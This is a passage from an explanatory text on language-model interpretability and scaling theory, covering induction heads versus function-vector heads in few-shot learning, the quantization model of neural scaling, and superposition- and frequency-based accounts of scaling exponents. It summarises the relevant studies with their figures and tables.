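The model learns the mixing weight s, which lies between 0 and 1. A head can then recognise B by the A before it without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did go through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this adds to the evidence from ablation, because ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head now, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

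Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the drop in loss came from induction heads. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence that induction heads cause most of the drop.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and drop appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
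| Smeared keys shift the drop | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation reduces the drop | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers. It had no ablations for its full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and relied partly on examples instead. One induction head in the largest model also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines of text by category, giving about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right kind. The paper suggests that such heads perform a looser kind of copying, in which they find earlier text similar to the current text and predict something similar to what followed it. If so, induction heads might account for few-shot learning as well.

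Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found instead that some heads copy single tokens, while others copy whole words and carry out word-level translation. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

### Few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads

The main alternative explanation to induction heads is function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then insert this average as the model processes a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers, and measure how far it restores the right answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some of the heads that mattered most for few-shot tasks did not behave like induction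 heads on repeated random tokens.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating many induction heads could therefore also remove function-vector heads.

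To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it seriously. Induction heads mattered more for the drop in loss in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three newer models.

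*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of a billion-parameter model lowered the average score on 19 few-shot tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4% for random heads. However, Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so removing those may have caused some of the drop.

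Sabry and Belz also tried to encourage copying by adding repeated random sequences to the training data. In their two smaller models, with 130 and 500 million parameters, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more widespread, but few-shot scores hardly changed. More induction heads do not guarantee better copying either. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component had only 4 induction heads, but they copied random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, which had 13 to 15.

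Induction heads could still matter as a stage in development. Yin and Steinhardt found that they appear around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also starts to rise about when induction heads appear. Yin and Steinhardt therefore suspect that induction heads help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

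### Training models without the incentive to copy

A direct test is to discourage copying during training and see whether few-shot learning still develops. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, they left out the loss on every token that completes a pair of tokens already in the context, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. They tested both models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of selecting it from the question.

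| Measure | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens left out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever exceed a prefix-matching score of 80% (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Choosing the first of three listed items | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Average on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer missing from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model was much worse at copying but about as good as the ordinary model at the 34 tasks. It did better than the ordinary model when none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question. Part of the ordinary model's score had come from repeating answers in the examples. On a sentiment classification task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right label was missing from the examples.

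Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying. After 5,000 steps, the model trained this way repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% when the copyable tokens were left out. So the loss of copying was not simply due to less training.

This is good evidence that few-shot learning can develop without the sudden jump, but weaker evidence that few-shot learning needs no induction at all, because some copying ability remained. A stricter version that also left out near-repetitions scored only 10.9% on the 34 tasks, though leaving them out may have removed other useful training signal. Every model had low accuracy on many tasks, and the main comparison used one random seed.

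The experiment also clarified what the in-context learning score measures. Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict. The ordinary model's score then showed no sudden jump and did not differ significantly from that of the model with suppressed copying.

Another causal study, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), estimated which training samples most encouraged induction heads in four models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were repetitive fragments of XML or LaTeX. Deleting up to 10% of the samples delayed the heads, duplicating them made the heads appear earlier, and the in-context learning score changed along with the heads. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning. But they used the loss-based score, so the result supports a link with copying and does not show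 whether induction heads underlie few-shot learning. Repetitive text might also strengthen other copying mechanisms.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Researchers can forecast when the circuit will appear in a model they have not yet trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the context size C (the number of tokens in each training sequence) and the batch size B (the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights). They fitted the number of updates before induction heads start to form:

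U = 573,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the context size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by about 35%, and doubling the batch size cuts it by about 23%. The predicted and observed points of formation, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

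Whether they form also depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial sequences and varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context with some other token after them. Reliability is how often the same token follows again. The best head's prefix-matching score reaches one half when

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

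The same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if a tenth of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only one in a hundred are. Continuations have to be reliable because a head that copies unreliable ones would often be wrong.

These formulas come from fitting data, and the effect of context size may depend on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay induction heads in its setting. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context provides more repetitions to learn from but also makes the right one harder to find. Their formula predicts when a mechanism appears, but not how much it will lower the loss.

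### From copying to the loss

To calculate the drop of 0.4, we would need to know how often copying helps at each position and by how much. Suppose copying lowers the loss by 2 on each token it predicts correctly, and that it can predict 10% of tokens at position 50 and 30% at position 500. Copying would then account for a drop of (0.3 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.4. These figures are invented, and a real calculation would also have to subtract the increase in loss from wrong copies, such as "Mrs Dursley" for "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues measured the drop and used ablation to attribute it to heads, but they did not derive its size.

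The experiment by Şahin and colleagues roughly measures how much copying lowers the overall loss. After 5,000 steps, the loss was 2.67 with ordinary training and 3.76 without the copyable tokens. The gap of 1.09 probably overstates the contribution of copying, because the second model had learned to avoid repetition. Six of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

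Induction heads therefore explain how models predict repeated sequences, which accounts for a substantial part of the fall in loss along the context and of the bump early in training. They don't explain few-shot learning as a whole, and they explain little of why larger models have lower loss. Olsson and colleagues found that loss fell along the context by roughly the same amount, 0.4, in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, where there is hardly anything to copy. A circuit-level account of a scaling law would have to include many other mechanisms. Some researchers think the smooth curve is an average over many sudden improvements like the one that occurs when induction heads form.

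## Do smooth scaling laws come from many discrete skills?

If a model learned everything as suddenly as it forms induction heads, but learned each thing at a different time and with only a small drop in loss, its average loss would fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a theory that predicts scaling exponents. They call each skill or piece of knowledge a quantum, and assume that a network has either learned it fully or not at all. Retrieving a particular fact or continuing a numbered list could each be a quantum.

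### Hutter's memorising learner

The mathematics goes back to Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, who looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law with the amount of data. Each training example shows one item from an endless list, and every item has a fixed label. The learner stores the labels it has seen and makes an error only when it meets a new item. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

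E(n) = Σ θ_i · (1 − θ_i)^n

An item that makes up one in a thousand examples has a 37% chance of being unseen after a thousand examples, and almost no chance of being unseen after ten thousand. So after n examples, most of the remaining error comes from items with a frequency of about one in n or less.

The shape of the curve depends on how common the items are. With a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If frequency falls exponentially from the most common item to the rarest, the error falls as 1/n, much faster than any language model's loss falls. Slow power laws appear when the frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to k^−(1+α). The error then falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), so an α of 0.1 gives an exponent of 0.09. Word frequencies in ordinary text come close to such a law. The most common English word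 occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third.

Hutter calls this model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the observed laws. The learner can't generalise to new items, and its size has no effect.

### From skills to exponents

Michaud and colleagues replace Hutter's items with quanta and add the size of the network. They make three assumptions:

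1. Prediction draws on a list of quanta, and the loss depends only on which of them the network has learned.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a network with n quanta has the first n on the list.
3. The share of tokens that need the k-th quantum is p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α), where ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1.

To get a formula, they also assume that each token needs exactly one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from b to a. The average loss is then a, plus b − a for every token whose quantum is still missing:

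L(n) = a + (b − a) · Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ a + constant · n^−α

With α = 1, for example, a network that has learned the first 10 quanta lacks the quantum needed to predict 5.8% of tokens, and one that has learned the first 20 lacks it for 3.0%. Each new quantum lowers the loss by less than the one before, but doubling the number of quanta always cuts the remaining loss by the same factor.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters holds a number of quanta proportional to N, and its loss falls toward the floor a, with the excess proportional to N^−α. For data, suppose a network needs τ examples that use a quantum to learn it. The k-th quantum comes up about D · p_k times in D examples, so the last quantum learned is the n-th, where D · p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls with an exponent of α/(1+α), the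 same as Hutter's. The exponent for training steps is also α/(1+α) if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

More data helps less than more parameters because rare quanta appear in few training examples. With α = 1, ten times as many parameters give ten times as many quanta, while ten times as much data gives only about three times as many.

The theory doesn't require all quanta to reduce the loss equally. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which rarer quanta start from a higher loss, and the result was still close to a power law. The assumption about frequencies matters much more because it directly determines the exponent. The theory therefore doesn't explain the exponent's value, which becomes a question about how often text requires different skills rather than about networks. The theory's testable predictions are the relation between the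 parameter and data exponents and the sudden appearance of single skills.

### A task made of 500 skills

To check their reasoning, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions. In multitask sparse parity, each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 identify one of 500 subtasks, and the other 100 are random. Each subtask depends on a fixed set of three of those 100 bits. The network has to learn which three and output whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The subtasks occur with frequencies proportional to k^−1.4, so α is 0.4.

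Small networks with one hidden layer learned this task as the theory predicts. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, and more frequent subtasks were generally learned first. The mean loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law in parameters, data and training steps, which shows that smooth scaling can arise from skills that are each learned suddenly.

The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps it predicts 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. Using −0.81 in the theory raises the prediction only to 0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably also contributes to the gap, because a curve steepens when there is little left to learn.

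The data exponent was also too high when α was small, probably because the researchers stopped training when the average test loss was lowest, before the networks had learned some of the rarer subtasks. Counting the subtasks learned later brought the number of learned subtasks close to the predicted D^(1/(1+α)). The parameter exponent was somewhat below α for small α and above it for large α. Since the predictions are this far off even on data designed to fit the theory, a moderate mismatch on real text can't refute the theory, and a moderate match supports it only weakly.

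### Token by token in Pythia

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models that differ mainly in size. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The mean loss of the six smallest models followed a power law, but the largest model did not fit the curve. The exponent was 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found.

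On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly between one model size and the next. Michaud and colleagues borrow a term from genetics and call these tokens monogenic, since a single quantum would explain the drop. On most tokens the loss improved at several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic, since predicting them well would take several quanta, each of which improves the prediction a little.

Pythia's losses don't form two groups as they do in the artificial task, where nearly every subtask is either solved or unsolved. Losses near zero are the most common, but the mean depends mostly on tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between one in 32 and about one in a thousand.

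The derivation assumes one quantum per token, so it needs no rule for combining quanta. Polygenic tokens, which depend on several quanta, are therefore a serious difficulty. If most tokens are polygenic, the theory needs a rule for what a network predicts when it has learned only some of the quanta a token requires. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the benefits of the quanta add up, but ablation experiments on real models give little reason to expect this.

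### Clusters of gradients

A direct test of the theory would be to find the quanta in a language model and count how often the model uses each one to predict text. Michaud and colleagues tried this on the smallest Pythia model, using 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction. Predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have gradients that point in similar directions, so they used an algorithm to group tokens with similar gradients.

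Many of the clusters made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, although the numbers differed. In most of the others, the model predicted the same token for the same reason each time. But not all were coherent, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta found this way often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the theory's power law. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^−1.083. Between the 100th and the 1,000th cluster, the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible. They also ran the method on sparse parity, where they knew the correct slope was −1.4, and it returned about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is larger than the difference between −1.083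 and −1.24.

Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that the model predicted badly. They also left out tokens that it could predict by copying from earlier in the text, because these were so common. The cluster sizes therefore don't measure how often skills are used in ordinary text, which adds to the doubt. The experiment shows that gradients contain information about shared skills, but it hardly tests the exponent.

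### Do the sharp drops survive a change of seed?

Pythia provided one model of each size, so a sharp drop on one token could also be an accident of a particular training run, a possibility Michaud and colleagues raised in 2023. Michaud's January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, reports that sharp drops can vanish in models trained from other random seeds.

Those tokens may still depend on a discrete skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show that a skill can be discrete in every run and still appear at different sizes in different runs. They trained small transformers on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the general method and those that had not. The proportion that had learned it rose gradually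 with model size. A researcher who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump with some seeds and steady improvement with others.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above that rate. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss, so scoring answers as simply right or wrong did not create them.

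The discrete skill here is mostly answering in the right format, and the models were not trained from scratch. Still, the result affects how to test for discrete skills. Averaging a token's loss over many seeds gives a smooth curve whether or not the skill is discrete, so a better test is to measure the spread of losses across seeds at a single model size. Only a discrete skill should produce two separate groups of losses.

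Random variation also conflicts with the assumption that networks learn quanta in a fixed order, but the average loss can still follow a power law. It falls as n^−α if the chance that a network has learned a quantum depends only on the quantum's rank relative to the typical number learned, and if networks almost always learn the most common quanta. The theory would then describe the average over many training runs.

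### Splitting the loss on a single token

A polygenic token might still hide several sudden improvements. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them by splitting up each token's loss by direction in weight space. This space has millions of dimensions, and they picked out a few dozen directions in which the loss had the greatest curvature. For each token and direction, they multiplied the slope of the loss by the distance the weights had moved, with a correction for curvature. They added up the results over training to get a separate loss curve for each token in each direction, then grouped tokens with similar curves.

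A small transformer that adds three-digit numbers shows the benefit of the new curves. Grouping answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, but not by whether they needed a carry. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only about half the digits needed one. With the new curves, the highest share was 97%. Carrying therefore leaves a recognisable trace in training that is not visible in the total loss.

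Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated this with a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Some groups matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and their loss along one direction changed suddenly while their total loss fell smoothly. This supports the idea that polygenic tokens combine several separate improvements. But for each direction, the researchers discarded the roughly half of tokens, on average, whose loss had risen. A sudden change in a curve may also reflect a rapid change in the weights, which affects every token sensitive to that direction. The researchers did not measure how often each skill is needed in text, so the study provides no evidence about the exponent.

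### Do the exponents match?

The relation between the parameter and data exponents can be checked without identifying a single quantum. If the parameter exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(1+α), which is always smaller. The best-known fits come from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which used the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the floor. The original fit gave a data exponent β of 0.28, and a later refit of the same results gave 0.37. The table compares these fits and several others with the theory.

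| Source | Parameter exponent | Predicted data or step exponent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, data | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Pythia, training steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit, data | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted, data | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The original Chinchilla fit is fairly close to the theory's prediction. But in the refit and in the work of Kaplan and colleagues, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which the simple form of the theory rules out. In the Pythia results, the data exponent is smaller than predicted. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the theory. The two Chinchilla fits, for example, produced quite different data exponents from the same training runs.

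### Size and data together

Michaud and colleagues also acknowledged that their theory lacked a trade-off between size and data. In the 2023 version, either the parameters or the data limit the number of quanta, whichever runs out first. In practice, a larger network reaches the same loss with less data. Michaud's 2026 essay includes a formula in which both resources limit the number of quanta at once:

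L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here U is the number of tokens in the training data, not counting repetitions. Under Chinchilla's formula, quadrupling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size, but under the quanta formula, a large model gains more from the extra data because a small one has no room for the additional quanta.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a grid of five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four data sets of 100 to 400 million tokens. The models went through the same data several times. The benefit of more data did grow with model size. The researchers fitted each formula to the three smaller data sets and predicted the loss on the largest. Their variant, SoftQ, has an extra constant that controls how sharply the limiting factor shifts from parameters to data.

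| Formula | Fitted constants | Typical error on the largest data set |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.006 |

The quanta formula succeeded on this held-out aggregate with fewer constants than Chinchilla's, but that does not show that skills are discrete. The rule for combining the two limits was chosen because it gives the right result when either resource is unlimited, not derived from how networks learn. Any theory in which parameters and data jointly limit one quantity could lead to a similar formula. The relation between the two exponents is also built into the formula, so the fit doesn't test it separately.

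The theory has nevertheless become a common starting point. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) treats it as one of two main explanations of scaling; the other is a model based on linear regression, which has no discrete skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to argue that a more expressive architecture should scale better because it can learn more discrete tasks with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data.

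### Skills that depend on other skills

The 2023 theory treats quanta as independent, but an induction head needs a previous-token head, and long multiplication needs addition. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) includes such dependencies. In this version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is, as before, the share of examples that need the quantum, and the new quantity κ is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network already knows. The paper's example is computing x⁸, which is hard to learn directly but easy for a network that can already square numbers, since it only has to square three times.

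They tested this on a version of sparse parity in which some subtasks use the results of others. Loss on a subtask that combined two parities fell in two steps. A network that has learned only one of the parities can answer with certainty half the time and must guess the rest, so its average loss is half a bit. The measured loss levelled off near this value, then dropped again when the network learned the other parity. In this polygenic example, where the composition rule is known, the benefits of learning each parity do not simply add up.

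The order of learning also depended on the data. When examples of a simple subtask and a more complex one built on it were about equally common, networks learned the simpler one first. When the more complex subtask was five times as common, they mostly learned it without building on the simpler one. Two networks trained on different mixtures of examples could therefore reach the same behaviour through different sets of quanta.

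Dependencies between skills might explain the power law in their frequencies. Basic skills, such as recognising a noun phrase, are few and used constantly, while specialised ones are many and rarely used. Suppose each level of specialisation has ten times as many skills as the level before, and text uses each of them a twentieth as often. The frequency then falls as k^−1.3, which gives an α of 0.3. When Minniti and colleagues generated data with this structure, the measured parameter exponents were within 6% of the prediction and the data exponents within 27%. They had imposed the relation between number and frequency, so the experiment does not test whether real text has it.

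The effect of a hierarchy on the learning curve depends on the task. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data generated by rules at several levels. When a network classifies such data and the rules are equally common, its error follows a single S-shaped curve, and the number of examples at which the error falls fastest grows exponentially with the number of levels. If the rule frequencies follow a power law, the error does too, with an exponent that depends on those frequencies. When a network predicts the next token, the hierarchy determines the exponent, and the rule frequencies affect only the finer details of the curve. A power law in a language model's loss is therefore not in itself evidence that skill frequencies follow a power law.

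### What is a quantum?

The 2023 definition of a quantum as an indivisible computational module does not specify how to recognise one. Features found by sparse autoencoders are an obvious but imperfect candidate. Researchers can already extract them in large numbers and count how often they are active, but a feature represents a property of the input, whereas a quantum is something the network does. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined features for Texas and for capitals to complete the prompt about Dallas, and both also contribute to many other predictions. The number of features and their frequencies also depend partly on the size of the autoencoder, which the researcher chooses.

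Parameter decomposition methods may be a better fit because they split a network's weights, not its activations, into simple components, and the theory assumes that each quantum takes up a share of the parameters. Only a few of these components matter for any one input. To qualify as quanta, they would also have to appear suddenly during training, and a larger model would need to contain roughly the same components as a smaller one, plus rarer ones.

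Minniti and colleagues instead search for quanta in the course of training. They trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers out in English, so that 123 becomes "one hundred twenty three". They measured how much each stage of training improved each prediction, then looked for groups of predictions that improved at the same time, which gave 13 candidate quanta. They built a second model from these, with about a third of the original's parameters, and its top choice matched the original's 85% of the time. The algorithm required each prediction either to use a candidate or not, so it could not have shown that skills are matters of degree. It did not require sudden learning, yet most of the candidates developed in separate bursts. The researchers have not tried the method on ordinary text and don't yet know whether the second model works the same way as the first.

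Without an agreed definition, it is hard to design an experiment that could refute the theory. A sharp drop in loss on one token counts as a monogenic token and a gradual decline as a polygenic one. Exponents that don't match can be accommodated too. Minniti and colleagues allow for rarer quanta that need more parameters or more examples, at rates given by two extra exponents, δ_P and δ_D:

parameter exponent = α/(1 + δ_P)

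data exponent = α/(1 + α + δ_D)

With suitable values of δ_P and δ_D, these formulas fit every row of the table of exponents, including the rows that the simple theory rules out. But choosing those values to fit the exponents explains nothing unless researchers also measure them independently. The same objection applies to Nagel's bridge principle for temperature. Michaud concedes in a 2026 essay that there is no clean experiment that would falsify the hypothesis.

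### A longer and longer tail

Michaud and colleagues point out that, if the theory is right, understanding a network amounts to listing its quanta. The power law then determines what share of predictions a list of the most common quanta would cover. The table shows this share for two values of α, calculated from the formula for p_k.

| Number of quanta understood, most common first | Share of predictions if α = 0.083 | Share if α = 0.34 |
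|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% | 92% |
| 1 million | 70% | 99.2% |
| 1 billion | 83% | 99.93% |

The lower value is Pythia's exponent for the mean loss itself. If it is right, a thousand mechanisms would explain less than half of what a model does, and a million would still leave out almost a third. With the higher value, which is Chinchilla's exponent for the loss above a floor, a thousand would explain nearly all of it. The higher value may be the better guide because the theory also describes the loss above a floor. The gradient clusters don't show which value is right, because their slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, is compatible with both.

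In either case, a larger model differs from a smaller one only in its rare mechanisms. Suppose one model has a million quanta and another, ten times as large, has ten million. If α is 0.083, the nine million additional quanta together affect about 5% of predictions, and even the most common of them applies only once in about 40 million tokens. The 10 million tokens in the Pythia experiment would probably not include an example of it. Induction heads and other circuits that researchers find on common kinds of prompt would be in both models, so they would explain almost none of the difference in loss.

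Deriving the scaling law would not, however, require a description of all nine million quanta. The formula uses only their frequencies and their effect on the loss, much as the pressure of a gas depends on the distribution of molecular speeds, not each molecule's path. A representative sample of mechanisms could be enough to estimate how these frequencies and effects are distributed, if researchers could recognise a quantum when they found one and the sample included enough of the rare ones. The gradient clusters are the only such sample from a language model so far, and they reach about the thousandth most frequent quantum.

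## Are scaling exponents set by the network's representations or by the data?

The quantization model derives scaling exponents from discrete skills that researchers can't yet reliably identify in a language model. Other theories derive the exponents without such skills, some from the way networks store features and others from statistics of the training text. If the statistics are enough, researchers can predict how fast a network's loss falls as it scales without knowing its circuits.

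### Crowded vectors

In a network with superposition, feature directions overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that these overlaps cause much of the loss, and that geometry determines how the loss depends on the network's width m (the number of dimensions in its residual stream).

The overlap of two vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in m dimensions is the cosine of the angle between them. If we turn the axes so that the first vector lies along one of them, the overlap is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/m on average.

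A network could arrange its vectors more carefully, but this would hardly help. Write n vectors of length 1 as the columns of a matrix W. The sum of all their squared overlaps, including each vector's overlap with itself, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of W times W transposed. There are m eigenvalues and they add up to n, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives n²/m. Subtracting the n self-overlaps and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining pairs gives

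average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Elhage, Hume and colleagues' toy network stored five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, which reaches this minimum of 3/8. For 50,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the minimum is about 1/780, compared with 1/768 for random directions.

When the network reads out one feature, every other active feature adds an error proportional to its overlap with that feature. Near the best possible prediction, a small error raises the loss roughly in proportion to its square. So if the number of active features doesn't change as the network gets wider, the loss from interference falls as 1/m, where m is the network's width.

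Liu, Liu and Gore tested this on similar toy networks, using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to control how many features the network stores. With weak superposition, the network keeps the most common features and drops the others. The loss is then the total frequency of the dropped features, as in the quantization model, and it follows a power law only if the frequencies do. With strong superposition, the loss falls roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions, but the exponent depends on the frequencies again when they are very uneven.

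In four families of open language models, the loss above a floor fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and Chinchilla's results imply 0.88. Both are slightly below 1. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and the theory doesn't cover the loss from having too few layers, so the comparison is not a clean test.

This theory is the closest of the scaling theories to interpretability, because its predicted exponent depends on an assumption about mechanisms. Weak superposition would give a different exponent. But the theory uses no specific circuits or features. It assumes only that the network represents many more features than it has dimensions, and that the features' directions are well spread out.

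### Rare features and common words

Superposition explains the effect of width but not of data. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) derives the effects of both network size and data from the rarity of features. In its model, feature j is active in a share j^−(1+a) of examples, and its value when active is ±j^−(1+b)/2. The network receives N fixed random mixtures of the features and learns only how to combine these mixtures to predict a weighted sum of the features.

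A network with N parameters can recover roughly the first N features. The data can be a tighter limit, because the network can't learn the weight of a feature that never occurs in training. With a = 1, for example, 10,000 examples contain only about 177 different features. When a is greater than zero, the exponents are

parameter exponent = a + b + 1

data exponent = (a + b + 1) / (a + 1)

If b = −1, all active features have the same size, and the exponents become a and a/(1+a). The quantization model has the same relation between its exponents, although learning here is not all-or-nothing. Finding this relation in real models would therefore be evidence that rare features matter, but not that networks learn skills suddenly.

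Sous and Winer also tried a network with a nonlinear layer. Rare features lowered its data exponent from about 1.5 to 1.2, so the asymmetry remained. They have not tested transformers. In their model, as in the simple form of the quantization model, the data exponent cannot be larger than the parameter exponent, but Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger data exponent.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) starts from token frequencies instead. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. Their model gives each of d tokens a fixed random vector of N numbers and learns a linear map from these vectors to next-token probabilities. They assume that the i-th most common token has frequency proportional to i^−α, and that the next token is equally predictable after every token.

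The effect of width depends on α:

- If α is above 1, the error due to limited width falls as N^−(α−1), a power law.
- If α is exactly 1, the error is proportional to log(d/N) while N is much smaller than d. Each tenfold increase in width then removes the same amount of error, not the same fraction.
- If α is below 1, extra width hardly helps until N is a sizeable share of the vocabulary.

In two real-text datasets, WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, α is about 0.94, so the model predicts no clean power law in width. When Enoch and Dohmatob fitted the bigram model to these texts, its errors closely followed the predicted curves.

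The random vectors in the bigram model also overlap, but its error doesn't fall as 1/m, so overlap alone doesn't determine the exponent. The toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* learn their vectors and use a nonlinear function that can suppress small interference, while the bigram model does neither. Either difference might explain the discrepancy.

### Predicting the exponent from text

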